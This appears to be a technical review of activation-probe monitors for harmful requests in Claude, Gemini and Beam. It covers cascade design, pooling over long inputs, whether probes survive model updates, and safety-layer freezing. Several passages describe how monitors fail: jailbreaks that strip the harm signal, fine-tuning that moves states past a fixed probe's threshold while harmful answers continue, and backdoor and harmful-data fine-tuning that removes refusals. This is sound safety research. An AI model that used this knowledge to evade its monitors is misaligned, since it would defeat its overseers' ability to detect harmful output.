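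This is the most direct evidence that a deployed detector benefits from reading more than one layer. A strict threshold can reconcile it with the open-model results, where readers of all layers beat a linear probe on one layer of Llama-3.1-8B by at most two points of F1. Suppose that harmless and harmful scores both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and that the threshold flags 0.1% of harmless exchanges. Increasing the gap between the two averages from 5 to 5.3 then halves the share of harmful exchanges the detector misses, from 2.8% to 1.4%, though the AUROC is above 0.999 in both cases.

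The test is limited evidence about layers. Each added layer also gives the probe several thousand more weights, so part of the benefit may come from a more flexible classifier, and a small neural network on one good layer might have recovered some of it. The team cut the exchanges off at 20,000 tokens, which leaves out the long inputs that caused the most trouble for Gemini's probes. It also counted an attack as stopped if the probe flagged the reply at any point, which the team acknowledges may understate attack success.

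### Averaging the probe with a separate classifier

On the same exchanges, the probe let through almost as few attacks as a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and fewer than a fine-tuned classifier about a third that size. But it flagged benign scientific requests more often. Setting the threshold on WildChat controls the false positive rate only for general conversation, and a biologist's questions are much closer to the forbidden subject than most chatbot requests.

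The team then averaged the probe's score with that of the Haiku classifier:

z = α·z_probe + (1 − α)·z_classifier

This let through far fewer attacks than either detector alone. Averaging the two fine-tuned classifiers helped much less, although it takes more compute. The gain depends on the detectors making different mistakes. With equal weights and a threshold of 0, a harmful exchange that one detector scores at −1 and the other at 3 averages 1, so it is flagged. If both detectors score it at −1, the average is also −1 and the exchange is missed.

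The probe and the Haiku classifier ranked the exchanges less similarly than the two fine-tuned classifiers did. All three had learned from the same distribution of examples, so *Constitutional Classifiers++* concludes that the probe uses signals that the other classifiers do not. This is plausibly because the fine-tuned classifiers are language models whose layers learned to judge the text, while the probe uses states that Claude computes to write a reply. But a linear formula and a whole network would probably make different mistakes even on the same states. A probe on Haiku's own states would help distinguish these explanations.

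The team chose α for each pair using the test exchanges themselves, which makes the averages look slightly better than they are. For the probe and Haiku, though, equal weights were close to the best, so tuning α can't have helped that pair much.

Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, a summary for general readers, also argues that internal states are much harder for attackers to manipulate than the model's output. But Chua and colleagues found that some successful jailbreaks removed most of the harmfulness signal from the prompt's states in two open models, which gives reason for caution.

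### Compute and refusals on Claude's traffic

In the production system, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores every exchange. When the score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5, and the final score is 0.55 times the probe's plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Anthropic's earlier cascades used the first stage's score only to decide which exchanges to forward, while this one reuses it in the final score.

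Anthropic ran the system on real traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026 as a shadow deployment, meaning that it scored traffic without acting on it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Because the probe uses almost no compute, the cascade formula gives a total of about 0.055 times the compute needed to run the second stage on everything. The same formula gives 0.43 for the previous cascade, 7.8 times as much, which agrees with the eightfold reduction the paper reports.

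| System | Compute, relative to the first row | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 red-team queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for whole exchanges | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier averaged | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

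According to Anthropic, the new system would add about 1% to the compute for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the original classifiers.

The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic describes an 87% drop, from the 0.38% reported for the original system in 2025 to 0.05%. The drop is about a third when measured from the newer version of that system in the first row of the table, and the two systems in between refused less than the final one. The rates come from different periods, so small differences may reflect changes in traffic, but these differences fit the finding that the probe flags more benign science.

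Red-teamers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system and found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to all the target questions. At the previous cascade's rate, the same number of attempts would have produced one or two vulnerabilities, so this result does not establish that the final system is safer. It does suggest that using less compute did not make the system obviously less secure.

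### Gemini's middle layer and very long inputs

Kramár and colleagues built probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read the layer halfway through the model. The paper and its appendices report no comparison with any other layer, and the team lists probes on all layers as untested. The team did vary, in detail, how a probe turns the states of many tokens into one score.

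Long prompts make this hard. The harmless long prompts in the test averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly computer code, while the team trained its probes on 3,175 examples that included no such long inputs. In a prompt of that length, 100 harmful tokens are about 0.01% of the text, so averaging over the whole prompt dilutes them almost completely.

An attention probe should cope better, because it learns which tokens to weight. It first passes each token's state through a small neural network to get features y_j, then computes

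score = Σ_j exp(q·y_j)·(v·y_j) / Σ_j exp(q·y_j)

The learned vector q determines how much weight a token gets, and v determines what it contributes. The team's probes add up several such scores, each from a head with its own q and v. But ordinary tokens still add to the denominator. If each harmful token gets 148 times the weight of an ordinary one, 100 harmful tokens in a 900,000-token prompt would get less than 2% of the total weight. The attention probe missed 88% of the long attacks.

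The team's MultiMax probe avoids the dilution by replacing the weighted average with the highest value of v·y_j in the prompt, which harmless text elsewhere cannot lower. But harmless text can raise the maximum, and the risk grows with prompt length. If each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of a spuriously high score, a 1,000-token prompt has a 0.1% chance of containing one, and a 900,000-token prompt has a 59% chance. MultiMax missed only 0.4% of long attacks but flagged 7.8% of long harmless prompts.

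The team chose a design between these two. It computes the attention-weighted average within every window of 10 consecutive tokens, then takes the highest average. A short harmful passage can fill a window, so the rest of the prompt does not dilute its score. A single odd token usually has to outweigh its neighbours to produce a high score.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Weighted error |
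|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| MultiMax probe | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.4% |
| Highest 10-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, given instructions | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

The last column combines nine kinds of error, weighting a flag on an ordinary harmless prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The window probe nearly matched the attention probe trained on long prompts. Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much because the states no longer fit in the processors' memory. AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models repeatedly rewrite programs to improve a score, tried about 2,500 designs and also found some that take a maximum over tokens. Its best design had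 a weighted error of 2.5%.

The team trained each design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the run that did best on validation data. This typically lowered the error by 0.3 percentage points, far less than the choice of design did.

The window probe did worse on attacks spread over several turns, missing 26% of them, compared with 14% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is probably due to a lack of data, since the training set contained only 41 such attacks. Kramár and colleagues also found that their methods do not significantly reduce the success rate of attackers who adapt to the detector.

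### Sending only the uncertain cases to a larger model

Running a probe on Gemini costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as classifying the same prompts with a language model. The Gemini team combined the two in a cascade with two thresholds for the probe's score. Prompts that score below the lower threshold count as harmless, those above the upper one as harmful, and only the rest go to Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose classification is final.

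Anthropic's cascade sends everything the probe scores highly to the second stage, which can reverse the probe's decision. In the Gemini design, the larger model never checks what the probe flags with high confidence, so it can't correct false alarms among those flags. This avoids running the larger model on obvious attacks, but they make up so little of real traffic that the reduction in compute is probably small.

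The cascade with the lowest error sent about 8% of prompts to Flash according to the main text, or about 3% according to an appendix. It made fewer weighted errors than the probe or Flash alone. Sending more prompts to Flash raised the error again, because Flash then overturned some correct verdicts. The team also reports a cascade that beat Flash with roughly a fiftieth of the compute. If every prompt took the same compute to classify, that would mean sending about 2% of prompts to Flash, so this figure probably describes a setting that sends fewer prompts to Flash than the 8% one. The margins of error are wide and overlap for most settings, so the evidence is stronger for the saving in compute than for the gain in accuracy.

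### A memory for long sessions

Gemini's window probe reads 10 tokens at a time. Each token's state can draw on earlier text, but the probe itself keeps no record of the conversation. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) added a memory to their probe, which they built for Beam, Reflection AI's 501-billion-parameter model. They tested the probe on sessions in which Beam or another model works as an agent, running commands and reading the results. The median session had about 19,000 tokens, and the longest had 221,000.

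The Iris Cyber Probe, as they call it, reads one layer's input, a state of 5,120 numbers. A small network reduces this to 64 features, which update a memory of 128 numbers:

m_t = (1 − g_t)·m_(t−1) + g_t·c_t

The candidate c_t and the gate g_t depend on the current token, and each entry of the memory has its own gate. A moving average with a factor of 0.5 follows the same rule with g fixed at 0.5, and after ten more tokens it retains less than 0.1% of what a token contributed. With a gate of 0.001, 37% remains after 1,000 tokens. The probe can therefore learn to keep some information about a session for a long time and drop other information quickly. It has about 350,000 parameters.

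Alfano and colleagues divided each session into chunks, each a single request, action or explanation, and used a language model to label every chunk. They set each detector's thresholds so that it flagged at most 5% of harmless validation sessions. The table gives results on 6,282 new sessions and includes Kimi K3, a language model that read the text with only instructions to guide it.

| Detector | Harmful chunks detected | Harmless chunks flagged | Harmful sessions detected | Harmless sessions flagged |
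|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 93.1% | 10.8% | 94.1% | 5.4% |
| Probe without memory | 83.3% | 8.7% | 92.7% | 5.3% |
| Attention probe | 88.4% | 16.7% | 93.0% | 6.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 72.7% | 7.2% | 92.6% | 5.9% |

Iris is better at finding where harm occurs in a session, but the four detectors are nearly equal at deciding whether a session contains any. Its 20-point lead over Kimi K3 on chunks overstates the difference, because Iris also flagged more harmless chunks. On partial AUROC, which accounts for this by comparing detectors at the same false positive rates, here up to 10%, Iris scored 0.88, the probe without memory 0.84 and Kimi K3 0.78, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Iris was also trained on a million labels produced by the same procedure as the test labels, an advantage that many detectors that read frozen layers have over guard models.

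Iris lost its advantage on 1,750 isolated requests about cybersecurity, where Kimi K3 and two other language models separated harmful from harmless requests slightly better at low false positive rates.

In sessions with some harm in them, Iris flagged 21% of the chunks labelled harmless, compared with 0.8% in wholly harmless sessions. When Alfano and colleagues looked at the flagged chunks, many appeared to contain harm that the labels had missed. The higher rate could also arise if Iris's memory of earlier harm lasts too long.

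Long sessions produced few false alarms. Iris flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions of up to a million tokens, compared with 0.65% for the probe without memory and 1.6% for the attention probe. Every method became less accurate at detection as sessions grew longer. Iris remained the most accurate, but only 29 test sessions had more than 128,000 tokens before the chunk being judged, so the evidence at that length is weak.

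When Alfano and colleagues replayed recorded attacks on Beam, the estimated success rate fell from 8.3% to 0.6%. The attackers had received no feedback from the probe, so this result does not measure how well it would work against people trying to evade it.

The Beam experiments also measured the probe's effect on output and waiting time, which is more practical than counting arithmetic operations. With 64 users at once, running the probe on a GPU that Beam was already using reduced the model's output by 4.8% and raised the typical wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own GPU cut the loss of output to 0.6% but required five GPUs instead of four.

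### Layers, pooling and training data

| Probe | Layers read | How it combines tokens | What each training label covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | All | Average of 16 tokens, later a moving average | A whole exchange |
| Gemini | One, halfway up | Highest 10-token window | A whole prompt |
| Iris, on Beam | One | Learned memory | One chunk |

Pooling made by far the largest difference for very long inputs. The attention probe and the window probe on Gemini read the same layer and were trained on the same short prompts, but the attention probe missed 88% of long attacks and the window probe missed 3%. Switching the linear probe to a moving average had a similar effect but caused many more false alarms. Pooling matters little when input length does not change between training and use. Kramár and colleagues tested their designs on 12 other classification tasks with Gemma-2 9B, and the median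 AUROC was 0.975 for the attention probe and 0.969 for versions that take a maximum.

Training data can substitute for better pooling, as the attention probe trained on long prompts shows, but that probe took 22 times the resources to train. Performance also depends on what the labels cover. Alfano and colleagues trained pairs of otherwise identical probes, one with a label for each chunk and one with a single label for each session. At one learning rate, each probe did better than its counterpart at the task its labels described. The partial AUROC for locating harmful requests was 0.90 with chunk labels and 0.64 with session labels. For judging whole sessions, it was 0.947 with chunk labels and 0.958 with session labels.

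The source of the data also had a large effect. Adding real deployment sessions and purchased examples to the synthetic training set, while keeping the number of chunks about the same, raised Iris's score on those sources from 0.70 to 0.84 and lowered its score on synthetic sessions by less than 0.01. With 10,000 chunks, probes with a memory did about as well as probes without one, and they did better only as the data grew towards a million chunks. Anthropic's linear probe, by contrast, did not improve when trained on more than a quarter of the available exchanges.

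The evidence that reading more layers helps is narrower. Only Anthropic compared different numbers of layers, and its other tests show that the 1.4% also depended on smoothing and the weighted loss. Alfano and colleagues tried the inputs to blocks 23, 26 and 30 in a search over 648 combinations of settings. The best settings used block 26 for three probe designs and block 30 for the other three. If one layer had been much better, it would probably have been best for all six designs, so the exact choice among nearby layers seems to matter less than pooling or labels. Testing three nearby layers one at a time doesn't show how much a probe would gain from reading every layer.

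The missing experiment would compare a window probe or a memory that reads every layer with the same design reading one layer, to show whether a more flexible way of combining tokens makes the extra layers unnecessary. The amount of data may explain why these designs have not been used on every layer. At two bytes per number, the states of one layer with 4,096 entries per token take up about 8 gigabytes for a million-token prompt, and those of 46 such layers take up 377. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend storing the states on disk when a probe reads a single layer, while Anthropic's team, which had to read every layer, found it faster to run the model again each time.

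## Whether a probe keeps working after ordinary further training

A probe reads the internal states of one model, and companies often fine-tune or replace the models they deploy. If every update broke the probe, its operator would have to collect labelled prompts and retrain it each time. In most experiments so far, an old probe still ranks harmful requests above harmless ones after an update. The threshold it uses to separate them is much less reliable, and a probe at the end of the chat template degrades more than one at the end of the user's request.

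### Reusing a base model's probe on its successors

Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One was the developer's instruction-tuned chat model. The other was a distilled reasoning model, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base model on about 800,000 samples curated with its larger model, R1.

Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, using the average state of each prompt's last eight tokens as input, and tested each probe on a kind of question missing from its training data. The prompts were raw text, without a chat template, so that all three models in a family received identical tokens. A model's harm direction runs from its average state for safe prompts to its average state for unsafe ones. In the table, rotation is the angle between the harm directions of the base model and its successor.

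| Base model | AUROC on the base model | On the distilled model | Rotation | On the instruction-tuned model | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 34.9° | 0.872 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 35.1° | 0.925 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 31.2° | 0.926 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 30.5° | 0.938 | 17.1° |

The AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.027. On OR-Bench, which no probe was trained on, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053. XSTest has only 450 prompts, so a real loss of a few hundredths could have gone unnoticed, and Tsatsos describes the accuracy as similar rather than proven equal.

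The angle was a poor predictor of how well a probe would transfer. The five rotations above 30° came with changes of −0.011 to +0.010, and the two smallest, of about 17°, with gains of 0.006 and 0.027. Distillation also rotated the harm direction about as much as it rotated 38 control directions, which Tsatsos built from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How". The direction for prompt length rotated more than the harm direction in every family.

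### Why a rotation can leave the ranking intact

A probe's score depends only on the part of a state that lies along its weight vector, w. Suppose that in the base model the average harmful state differs from the average harmless one by (4, 0), where the first number is the difference along w and the second is the difference in a direction at right angles to w. If further training changes this to (4, 2.3), the harm direction has rotated by 30°, but the gap along w is still 4. As long as the scores are no more spread out than before, the probe ranks prompts just as well.

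A new probe trained on the successor could use the whole gap, which is now 4.6. This fits another of Tsatsos's results, that in all eight cases a probe trained on the successor did slightly better than the original probe had done on the base model.

The gap along w can also shrink. If the difference keeps its length of 4 while rotating by 30°, the probe sees only 4 × cos 30°, or about 3.5. The effect on AUROC is still modest. When both classes' scores follow bell curves with the same standard deviation,

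AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

Here d is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. An AUROC of 0.93 corresponds to a d of 2.09. Multiplying d by cos 30° reduces it to 1.81, which lowers the AUROC only to 0.90.

If the states are equally spread in all directions, the old probe in both examples captures a fraction cos θ of the separation available in the successor. For the distilled models this predicts 82% to 86%, but the old probes captured 88% to 98%. The states may vary so much in the directions the old probe ignores that a new probe gains little from using them. Four models are too few to be confident of this explanation, and the instruction-tuned models showed no such pattern.

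### What the transferred probes detect

A probe can keep working from one model to the next even if it learned a shortcut, such as spotting certain words, instead of the concept of harmfulness. To test for this, Tsatsos trained classifiers on the text alone. The best one, which counted sequences of three to five characters, had an AUROC of 0.728 on XSTest. A classifier using single words scored 0.679, and one using prompt length scored 0.508. The base-model probes beat the best text classifier by 0.15 to 0.20, so on these prompts they used more than spelling and vocabulary.

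The probes' advantage over the text classifier was smaller on OR-Bench, where the classifier scored 0.640 and the probes scored between 0.669 and 0.840. The probe for Llama-3.1-8B scored lowest, only 0.03 above the classifier, which is little evidence that it detected anything beyond wording.

False alarms also rose on the distilled models. At the same default threshold, the probes flagged 38–68% of OR-Bench's hard negatives, compared with 29–42% on the base models, although their AUROC had hardly changed. Thresholds had already transferred poorly from XSTest to OR-Bench on the base models, so an operator has reason to check the threshold after changing either the model or the kind of traffic.

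### Benign fine-tuning at two token positions

Tsatsos did not measure whether the successors refused harmful requests. Cao and colleagues measured refusals and probe performance together in 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, all trained on harmless data. They used three collections of general instructions (Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca) and two of specific tasks (GSM8K's mathematics problems and MedQA's medical exam questions). Most versions were trained with low-rank adapters on only 1,600 examples. They ran each combination of model and dataset three times. For two of the models, they also fully fine-tuned versions on the instruction collections.

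The team trained the probes on the original chat models, with one probe at each layer for the request's last token and another for the template's last token. They used requests from AdvBench and HarmBench as harmful examples and from Dolly and Alpaca as harmless ones. They then applied the probes unchanged to the fine-tuned models. Because the AUROC started near 1, they also measured d, the distance in standard deviations between the average scores of harmful and harmless requests. The table shows what share of the original d remained at the template's last token, as a median over the later layers. Refusals count as weakened if the model's compliance rate on harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points.

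| Model | Harmful compliance before | After, where refusals weakened | Share of d kept, refusals weakened | Share of d kept, refusals held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 34–59% | 0.27–0.34 | 0.89–1.02 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 23–34% | 0.44–0.53 | 0.62–0.89 |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 46–92% | 0.44–0.49 | 0.69–0.96 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3% | 18–24% | 0.33–0.37 | 0.42–0.94 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0% | 12–48% | 0.20–0.45 | 0.46–0.93 |
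| Qwen3-14B | 1.4% | 13–36% | 0.35–0.49 | 0.51–0.85 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 13–22% | 0.57–0.76 | 0.88–0.99 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.7% | 11–22% | 0.41–0.50 | 0.78–0.91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, full fine-tuning | 0.7% | 54–84% | 0.23–0.26 | No such runs |
| Qwen3-8B, full fine-tuning | 3.1% | 41–71% | 0.32–0.41 | No such runs |

At the request's last token, by contrast, every fine-tuned model kept 0.97 to 1.13 times the original separation, with an AUROC of at least 0.998, including a Ministral model that complied with 92% of harmful requests. The states at that token had moved, often by about half the distance between the two class averages, but this did not reduce the gap along the probe's direction.

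How much refusals weakened depended heavily on the training data. On Llama-3.1-8B, all nine adapter runs on general instructions weakened refusals, but compliance stayed between 0.3% and 1.4% after training on GSM8K or MedQA. MedQA did not weaken refusals in any model, and GSM8K did so only in OLMo-2-13B, where compliance rose by 23 to 35 points.

At the template's last token, harmful requests drifted towards the harmless side while harmless ones stayed where they were. In the models with weakened refusals, the probe's old threshold typically missed 39% of harmful requests at this token, compared with at most 3% at the request's last token. The AUROC at the template's last token was still at least 0.981, so a new threshold would have recovered most of the missed requests.

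Some change at this position is unsurprising, because the model computes the first word of its answer there and fine-tuning trains it to give new answers. A probe for request length, which has nothing to do with harm, also lost separation at the template token. But the harm signal followed the refusals much more closely than the length signal did. The requests that a model went on to answer had drifted furthest, which supports Zhao and colleagues' account of this position as the one that tracks refusal. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes a similar contrast for authorship, where post-training hardly changed probes on the text itself but often weakened those at the final position.

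After 25 of the 200 training steps, the models whose refusals weakened had already lost half their separation at the template token, while compliance had risen by only 9 of its eventual 22 points. A developer could watch for this drop in separation during fine-tuning, though it may not cause the loss of refusals.

Scores at the request's last token are near-perfect partly because the harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections. Matching the prompts for length changed little. On harmful requests from StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench and ordinary requests from two other collections, models with weakened refusals kept a median of 84% of the separation at the request's last token and 46% at the template token.

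These unfamiliar prompts also make it harder to choose a probe position. Before any fine-tuning, the request-token probe caught only 27% to 51% of the unfamiliar harmful requests at its original threshold, while the template-token probe caught 97% to 99%. But the template-token probe also flagged 47% to 83% of OR-Bench's hard negatives, compared with 1% to 6% for the request-token probe. Even at the position that holds up best under fine-tuning, a probe therefore needs a threshold suited to the prompts it will be used on.

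### How separation can fall while AUROC stays the same

Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, seem to contradict the result at the request's last token. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on Alpaca, sometimes mixing in malicious examples, and found that benign and malicious inputs became less separate in most layers. Their measure is a form of Fisher's ratio, computed on states averaged over tokens:

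S = (distance between the two class averages) / (average distance of a state from its own class average)

The ratio fell most in the versions trained on more malicious data. The model gave harmful answers to 3% of malicious prompts when trained with no malicious data, and to 40% when 5% of the training data was malicious. In two-dimensional plots of the states, the classes moved closer together and the malicious inputs spread out.

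The ratio S can fall without reducing the AUROC, because S includes spread in every direction and a probe uses only one. Suppose the harmful states are at (4, 3) and (4, −3) and the harmless ones at (0, 3) and (0, −3). The averages are 4 apart and each state is 3 from its own average, so S is 1.33. If fine-tuning moves the states to (4, 8), (4, −8), (0, 8) and (0, −8), S drops to 0.5, but a probe that uses only the first coordinate still separates the two groups perfectly.

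AUROC also changes very little when the classes start far apart. By the bell-curve formula, reducing d from 8 to 4 lowers the AUROC only from almost exactly 1 to 0.998. This happened in Cao and colleagues' results at the template token, where d fell by more than half in many models while the AUROC stayed above 0.98.

Tan and colleagues report no AUROC after fine-tuning, so we can't tell how much ranking ability their models lost. Their other measure of separation, which counts refusal phrases in text decoded from intermediate layers, fell sharply. This shows a loss of refusal, which Cao and colleagues found could happen while harm remained readable. Tan and colleagues also trained differently, making ten passes through their data and often including malicious examples.

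They then used probes from the original model to repair the fine-tuned one. They compressed its weights to 8 bits and adjusted the compression to push malicious inputs further to the harmful side of each probe. This reduced harmful answers from 40% to 8% in the version trained with 5% malicious data, so the old probe directions still affected the model's behaviour. The repair does not show that refusals had failed because the classes overlapped, since pushing harmful states further out might trigger refusals either way.

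### Larger losses on less easily separated prompts

The strongest evidence for retraining probes comes from Duan's *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026). Duan trained probes on Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested them after twelve kinds of model update. These included quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, and fine-tuning with low-rank adapters. Across four detection tasks, quantization lowered the probes' AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 2% of cases, compared with 43% for adapters and 54% for adapters on an already quantized model.

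Across all kinds of update, harmfulness probes lost at least that much in 36% of cases. Their median AUROC before the updates was 0.946, so a loss of separation would visibly lower AUROC sooner than it would for Cao and colleagues' probes. Duan also read the last token of the chat-formatted prompt, which was the more fragile position in Cao and colleagues' models. But position cannot fully explain the losses, because probes that read the model's replies lost as much or more.

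New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance, so most of the information was still there. A similar loss can occur in reinforcement learning. Tsatsos had to leave that out because the available models had barely changed from their base versions. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), which does not concern harm, a frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714 during reinforcement learning on code. A probe refitted to the later model reached 0.792, recovering about half of the loss.

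### Training a model against its own probe

None of these updates aimed to change a probe's score. A developer might do so deliberately, by penalising a model whenever a probe detects harm in its answers. The worry is that the model would learn to hide harm from the probe while continuing to produce it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests this on Mistral-7B-Instruct and on a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with its refusals removed. For each token of an answer, the penalty is

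loss = max(0, 1 + z)

where z is the probe's score and positive scores indicate harm. The penalty disappears once z falls to −1. A second term limits changes to the model's output on harmless requests.

When the probe stayed fixed, the loss fell to zero but the models kept giving harmful answers. Training had moved the states of harmful and harmless answers in the same direction, until both were on the harmless side of the probe's boundary. This is close to the uniform shift that can leave the AUROC at 1 while the probe misses every harmful prompt.

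Training the model against a probe that was refitted after each step substantially reduced harmful answers. The probe's direction rotated by up to about 90° as the model changed. However, the models rarely learned to refuse outright. They often produced disrupted text or reinterpreted the request, for example by treating a question about making a bomb as a request for a recipe.

New linear probes could still detect harm after training. Their AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.90 on models trained against refitted probes, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training. The range was the same for models trained against fixed probes. These are the best scores over all layers, so a probe tied to one layer might do worse.

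The new probes were tested on answers from an existing collection, so their scores show that a trained model still distinguishes harmful text when reading it. The scores are weaker evidence about whether a probe could detect the model writing disguised harmful content. In one harmless dessert recipe, a new probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb", which suggests it was responding at least partly to the word itself.

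### What to recheck after an update

The false positive rate at the threshold in use is the first thing to remeasure after further training. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) kept probes and thresholds fixed through 16 updates of public models. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. The false positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and at least halved in one, while the AUROC never changed by more than 0.006.

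The share of harmless prompts the probe flagged rose most when the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B replaced the base model, from 1.0% to 15.1%, although the AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. The update from version 0.1 to 0.2 of Mistral's instruction-tuned model would have looked like an improvement to an operator who tracked only false alarms. The probe flagged far fewer harmless prompts, but the share of harmful prompts it caught fell from 74% to 37%.

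Changes in the average and spread of the scores for harmless inputs explained most of the problem. Suppose these scores follow a bell curve and the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above the average, so the probe flags 1% of harmless inputs. An update that raises every score by one standard deviation increases this to 9%. If the spread also grows by a quarter, the probe flags 14%.

An operator who has kept a set of harmless prompts can make this repair without new labels, by scoring the prompts with the updated model and moving the threshold until it flags 1% of them again. With 1,000 stored prompts, this brought the false positive rate on other prompts to within 2% of its target on average. At a 1% target, only about ten of the 1,000 prompts fall above the threshold, so a larger set gives a steadier result.

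The stored harmless prompts should include hard negatives, which are harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and the operator should score these separately. After an update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, Shire and Kim's probe flagged about 1.2 times as many harmless prompts as before on WildGuardMix but 2.2 times as many on XSTest, which contains such hard negatives. The operator should also run the test in the format the model will use, because a new chat template or default system prompt can also change the scores.

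A new threshold restores the false positive rate but may not restore detection, so the operator has to measure detection on stored harmful prompts. After the first Mistral update, the probe with its corrected threshold caught 35% of harmful prompts, down from 40% originally. If detection has fallen too far, retraining the probe on the new model may recover it. Duan also restored AUROC without new labels by mapping the updated model's states back to the old model's states. When Shire and Kim tried such mappings, the false positive rate often remained well off target, so the operator would still need to check the threshold afterwards.

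Cao and colleagues' probes at the request's last token worked almost perfectly on versions of Llama-3.1-8B that complied with more than half of the harmful requests, so the model's refusals need a separate test.

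## Freezing layers to protect refusal from harmful fine-tuning

Harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals by accident, and training on as few as ten to a hundred harmful examples can remove them almost entirely. A company that lets customers fine-tune its models therefore needs protection against the data they supply. One proposal is to find the layers in which a model distinguishes harmful requests and freeze them while the other layers train. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, reported that this largely preserved refusals. In October 2026, Lee, Lee and colleagues, in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, tested the method with directly harmful training data and found that freezing the layers preserved almost no refusals at 100 examples.

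### Locating the safety layers

Li, Yao and colleagues studied four aligned models: Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Llama-2-7B-chat, Gemma-2B-it and Phi-3-mini. At every layer, they measured the cosine similarity between the last-token states of two queries. Some pairs contained two normal queries, and others contained one normal and one malicious query. For example, average cosines of 0.95 for the normal pairs and 0.85 for the mixed pairs would correspond to angles of about 18° and 32°, a gap of 14°. Baek reports in slides summarising the paper that a clear gap appeared in the middle layers.

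The base versions showed no such gap (Phi-3's has not been released), so Li, Yao and colleagues concluded that alignment creates the safety layers. This conclusion seems to conflict with the results of Zhou and colleagues, whose probes separated malicious from normal prompts in base models almost perfectly. However, cosine similarity, like the ratio that Tan and colleagues used, depends on the whole state, while a probe reads only one direction.

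Suppose every state in a base model has one component that is always 10 and a second that is −0.5 for normal queries and 0.5 for malicious ones. The angle between a normal and a malicious state is then under 6°, but a probe that reads the second component makes no mistakes. If alignment changes that component to −4 and 4, the angle grows to 44° while the probe's accuracy stays the same. The gap may therefore show where alignment amplifies a distinction that the base model already makes.

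The gap gives only a rough location. To find the boundaries, Li, Yao and colleagues used over-refusal, the mistaken refusal of harmless questions that contain alarming words. They multiplied the weights in a range of layers by a factor slightly above 1, counted the mistaken refusals, and extended the range one layer at a time. According to them, adding a safety layer raises the count, while adding an unrelated layer weakens the effect of the safety layers. For example, if strengthening layers 6–11 produced 48 mistaken refusals, layers 6–12 produced 55, and layers 6–13 produced 50, the upper boundary would be layer 12.

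They located the safety layers at 6–12 in Llama-3-8B, 6–14 in Llama-2-7B and 11–15 in Phi-3-mini, which have 32 layers each, and at 6–11 in Gemma-2B, which has 18. Scaling gives better evidence about refusals than cosines do, because it shows what happens when the model is changed. But it shows only how the finished model uses these layers, and further training can change how the model uses all the others.

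### Results on ordinary and backdoor data

The defence, Safely Partial-Parameter Fine-Tuning (SPPFT), sets the gradients of the safety layers to zero and trains the rest of the model. On Llama-3-8B it freezes 7 of the 32 layers. The tests included ordinary instruction data and data that trains a model to misbehave when a request contains a hidden trigger (backdoor data). Models trained with SPPFT gave far fewer harmful answers than fully fine-tuned models and did about as well on the new tasks. Freezing also reduced training compute.

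Baek notes that the team tested only a few models, used a small private dataset of 721 items and did not try strong jailbreaks. The slides list harmful data among the training scenarios, but Lee and colleagues say the published evaluation used only backdoor or ordinary instruction data.

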